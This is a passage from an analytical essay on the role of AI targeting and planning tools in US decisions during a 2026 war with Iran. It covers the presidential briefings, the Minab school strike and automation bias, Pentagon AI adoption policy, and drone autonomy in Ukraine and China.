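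*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives part of the White House's own breakdown: more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. These make up about 38% of the total. The count doesn't show how many targets US forces destroyed, how many Iran repaired, or whether hitting them advanced the war's aims.

By July Cooper was telling the White House that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to sources O'Connor cites. In late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In Defense One, Joshi similarly finds "operational excellence" but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims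 of the war.

This problem is older than AI. O'Connor compares Cooper's difficulty with remarks by American leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan. But software that makes one kind of option much easier to produce could make the problem worse. A staff that can generate another thousand targets in an afternoon has a strike option ready whenever the president asks, while a diplomatic option still takes weeks of talks.

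### How the options reached the president

President Trump had military options by mid-January but held off. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he did so partly because other countries urged restraint and partly because ships and troops had moved to the Caribbean. Davidson and colleagues wanted every option paper to state that kind of trade-off.

The fullest account of the next stage is a New York Times report, which Shevchuk summarises in *How Donald Trump decided to go to war with Iran*. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented a plan to Trump in the White House Situation Room. The Israelis argued that a joint campaign could destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks, leave the regime too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz, and prepare the way for an uprising. So the plan that started the discussion came from an ally's leader and had not gone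 through American staff.

American officials then gave the plan some of the scrutiny that the chain is meant to provide. Intelligence analysts split the plan into four parts. They judged that the United States could kill the supreme leader and cripple Iran's power to threaten its neighbours, but that an uprising and a change of regime were unrealistic. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, repeatedly warned that a long campaign would drain stocks of interceptor missiles and that Iran might close the strait. He set out options and risks without saying whether war would be a mistake, and some of those present thought he was arguing for several positions at once. Officials also told the White House that Iranian missiles might overwhelm the defences of US bases, according to Stewart and Ali, and briefers called the operation "high-risk, high-reward".

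Cooper flew to Washington and briefed Trump on 26 February, with Caine present (Flaherty and Scott, 2026, *Top Mideast commander briefs Trump on military options on Iran*). At the final meeting that day, Trump asked to hear the options and then asked each person for their view. The vice president told him the operation was a bad idea. The secretaries of the treasury and energy, who would have had to deal with the oil market, were not there, and neither was the director of national intelligence. Trump approved the operation the next afternoon, 22 minutes before the deadline Caine had given him.

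None of these accounts mentions AI. The closest link is in Stanley's testimony, where he described Maven as a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from front-line operators to the chairman and the president. That may mean Trump looked at Maven's map, or only that his briefers took pictures from it. Neither would show that software drafted or ranked the options. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that Maven can draft possible courses of action, but the department declined to give examples from Iran. According to Klare, when Stanley described such courses of action at a conference in March, he meant which unit should strike a target, from what direction and with which weapon. A president chooses among much broader options.

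No source cited here links an AI system's output to the options Trump considered. AI could still have contributed to the analysis behind those options, such as the estimates of interceptor stocks or the assessment of an uprising. The people considering the options might not have known, which is why Shanahan wants the use of AI disclosed.

Reports on later briefings also identify people who briefed or advised Trump, but do not describe how staff produced the options. During a ceasefire in the spring, Cooper presented options for a "short and powerful wave of strikes", according to TRT World's *CENTCOM chief presents Trump with 'final blow' strike options against Iran*. Fighting had resumed by mid-July, when Trump met his advisers about much larger strikes, according to Axios' *Trump held Situation Room meeting on massive new Iran strikes* (2026).

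### Two minutes of successful strikes

More is known about what Trump saw of the results. NBC News reported in March that military officials compiled a daily video for him of the biggest and most successful strikes of the previous 48 hours. It usually ran about two minutes, and one official described it as "stuff blowing up", according to Mediaite's *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of ‘Stuff Blowing Up’*. Trump also talked to military and intelligence advisers. But in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, one official said that the information Trump received emphasised American successes and gave comparatively little detail about Iran's actions.

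Particle.news's *Trump Is Shown Daily Two-Minute Iran War Highlights That Emphasize U.S. Strikes* gives an example from the same NBC report. Trump reportedly learned from the press that an Iranian strike had damaged five US refuelling aircraft in Saudi Arabia. The White House rejected critics' claim that he was getting a narrow view. Those critics were anonymous, and some may have opposed the war.

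If the reports are right, people selected what to report, as they did in the Gulf of Tonkin. Such a combat network automatically collects images of its own strikes, so the best clips are always available. Evidence that Iran was adapting would have taken an analyst longer to assemble and would have been less compelling on video.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, until a fence went up between them at some point from 2013 to 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and its records led to the school becoming a target, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One cites. Central Command apparently failed to check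 those records against analysis from the agency that studies satellite imagery.

The error therefore began with an old record. Anyone who relied on that record later could have treated the site as military in good faith. A lawyer would have assessed the strike as an attack on a military base, and a weapons specialist would have chosen a missile suited to one. Their reviews would have repeated one source without confirming it.

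The first public account was also wrong. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Trump blamed Iran before the military had finished its investigation. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (PressTV, 2026) cites officials in the inquiry as saying that US officials knew within hours that their own forces were responsible. PressTV is Iranian state media and has an interest in that claim. Nothing published shows whether anyone told Trump that US forces were responsible before he spoke.

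Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, according to Klare, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on information from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's summary, the investigation listed old intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI goes well beyond that summary. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

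These accounts can all be true. If a database lists a school as part of a base, software that uses the database may recommend the school as a target, as a clerk might. The error would then come from the bad record. The more serious charge is that staff trusted the system to do checks that analysts used to do, which would be automation bias. Anonymous officials have made that charge, but no published official finding has established it.

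Longer target lists take more work to check, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to confirm that a target still matches its file. Checking 1,000 targets would take 333 hours, which is about 17 hours for each member of a 20-person cell, or ten minutes each for 2,000 people. A small cell with good software can produce a list as fast as a large one, but it has far fewer people to question it. If one record in 1,000 is dangerously out of date, a list of 13,000 targets contains 13 such records. Reviewers who catch nine in ten would miss one or two, and those who catch half would miss six or seven.

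Software could also have prevented the strike. A program could flag any building whose record is older than the latest image of it, or any target close to a place that maps list as a school. Such a check works only if the comparison data is newer than the record, and at Minab the satellite images were reportedly outdated too. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

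The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own inquiry into the strike. The inquiry began in March and was still unpublished in late November, almost nine months after the strike. By comparison, the navy's 1988 report on the *Vincennes* came out in less than seven weeks. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

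### Planning tools and staff work

Maven is used mainly for tasks close to the use of weapons, while other tools are meant for the planners who write courses of action. The best known is Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025 with Scale AI as the lead contractor. It is intended for the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. A vendor claims it saves 36% of planning time. At that rate, a 72-hour planning process would take about 46 hours, which could matter a great deal in a crisis. But the figure does not show whether the plans were as good, or whether officers used the time they saved to check them.

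In June, Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* on a newer, "agentic" kind of tool, which carries out a series of steps by itself, such as searching files, running calculations and drafting a result, instead of answering one question at a time. If it generates options within seconds, as intended, the 20-minute check in the example above would take far longer than generating the option. Tucker notes concerns about how much power such agents should have and who governs them.

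Other projects are meant for higher levels of command. Stanley told Congress that his office and European Command were developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative to support decisions, and that Indo-Pacific Command was working on a tool for judging supplies and risk. He gave no results for either. According to Harper, Stanley told a conference in September that the Pentagon was good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data for a fight of 90 or 180 days. Caine's warnings about interceptor stocks concerned the same supply problem. If a system can find 1,000 targets in Iran but can't show how striking them would weaken the defence of Asia, it doesn't provide all the information a president needs.

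The evidence on chatbots mostly concerns routine work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, had more than 1.2 million users by May and now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. The versions Vincent describes handle sensitive but unclassified material, for jobs such as policy papers, logistics and travel forms. This is not evidence that commanders use them to decide on operations. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* that fewer than half of Pentagon employees use AI at all, and that it is uncertain whether the work is any good.

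In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on his experience as a staff officer at the Pentagon and the White House. He says that most such officers still make charts, write papers, give briefings and get other offices to agree, as their predecessors did in 1956. He wants to automate much of this work, but warns that too much automation would weaken officers' judgement and that uneven automation would disrupt coordination among teams.

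Uneven automation may already be a problem between Central Command and Washington. If a regional command can revise a strike plan in hours while the Joint Staff still checks it by hand against other regions' needs, the plan will reach the White House before any objections. AI tools are also spreading through ordinary office systems, where an error in a briefing draft is harder to notice than a missile that hits a school. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that this spread deserves more attention than it gets.

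### Thirty days to deploy a new model

American policy strongly favours speed. The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy*, released on 12 January 2026, requires the department to adopt leading commercial models within 30 days of release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory rules on testing, contracting and hiring. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects and has not commented on their progress.

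National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed in June, makes assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that systems should be reliable, controllable and lawful. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it does not specify which office is responsible for assurance or provide money for it, although it also calls for new models to be in use within a month.

The arguments for moving quickly are serious. Stanley argued that older procurement programmes often delivered tools that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. A year-long test is of little use if the supplier replaces the model every few months. Older models and tired, overloaded analysts also make errors. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers had to go, but they complain that the Pentagon has not built anything to replace them.

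The evaluators' workload could itself be a problem. If each of the eight authorised companies released a major model every three months, evaluators would receive 32 a year, or about one every 11 days. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old, so the exact rates don't apply to current ones. But Kane and Chaudhry expect officers who meet unexplained failures to stop trusting a tool and work around it, in which case rushing adoption would not speed it up.

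Stanley says that his office tests its algorithms diligently and that people and machines should catch each other's mistakes. The Minab case suggests that testing a model by itself would not be enough, because a language model could have passed every test and still have worked from a ten-year-old record. Testers would have to test the whole system, including its staff, by planting outdated records and counting how many reached the final list.

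### Ukraine and China

In Ukraine, both sides jam each other's radio links, so some drones now carry a small computer that can finish an attack without the operator. Typically, the operator marks a target on the video while the link still works, and the drone tracks the target and steers itself for the last few seconds after the video is lost. Russia's V2U drone would be much more autonomous than this if it can find its own targets without a person choosing them.

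There are too many drones for political leaders to approve each flight. Stanley described a war in which factories build millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. Even one million a year would mean about 2,700 flights a day. Leaders can set general rules, such as how far the drones may fly and what they may attack, but they can't follow individual missions or call back a drone that has lost its link. Being unable to recall a drone matters little over a trench in the middle of a war, but it would matter far more on the first night of a crisis if a government agreed to a ceasefire while drones were searching for launchers across a border. The war in Ukraine provides no evidence on that case, because Ukraine's leaders had decided to fight before these drones appeared.

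Evidence about China is much weaker, and most of it comes from published research. In 2024, researchers from institutions including the army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions they had built on an openly available model from the American company Meta. They hoped later versions would help with planning and command decisions. Scientists at a Chinese military college have also described a virtual commander that runs in laboratory wargames. Neither project shows that a Chinese headquarters relies on such a tool.

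*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) reviews public work on military planning software from several countries and notes that security restrictions make it hard to judge how mature such systems are. American officials have at least had to answer questions from Congress and the press about Iran, while Chinese commanders don't face such questions and have not fought a major war since 1979. Chinese papers show what researchers are trying to build, but not what reaches the Central Military Commission or Xi Jinping.
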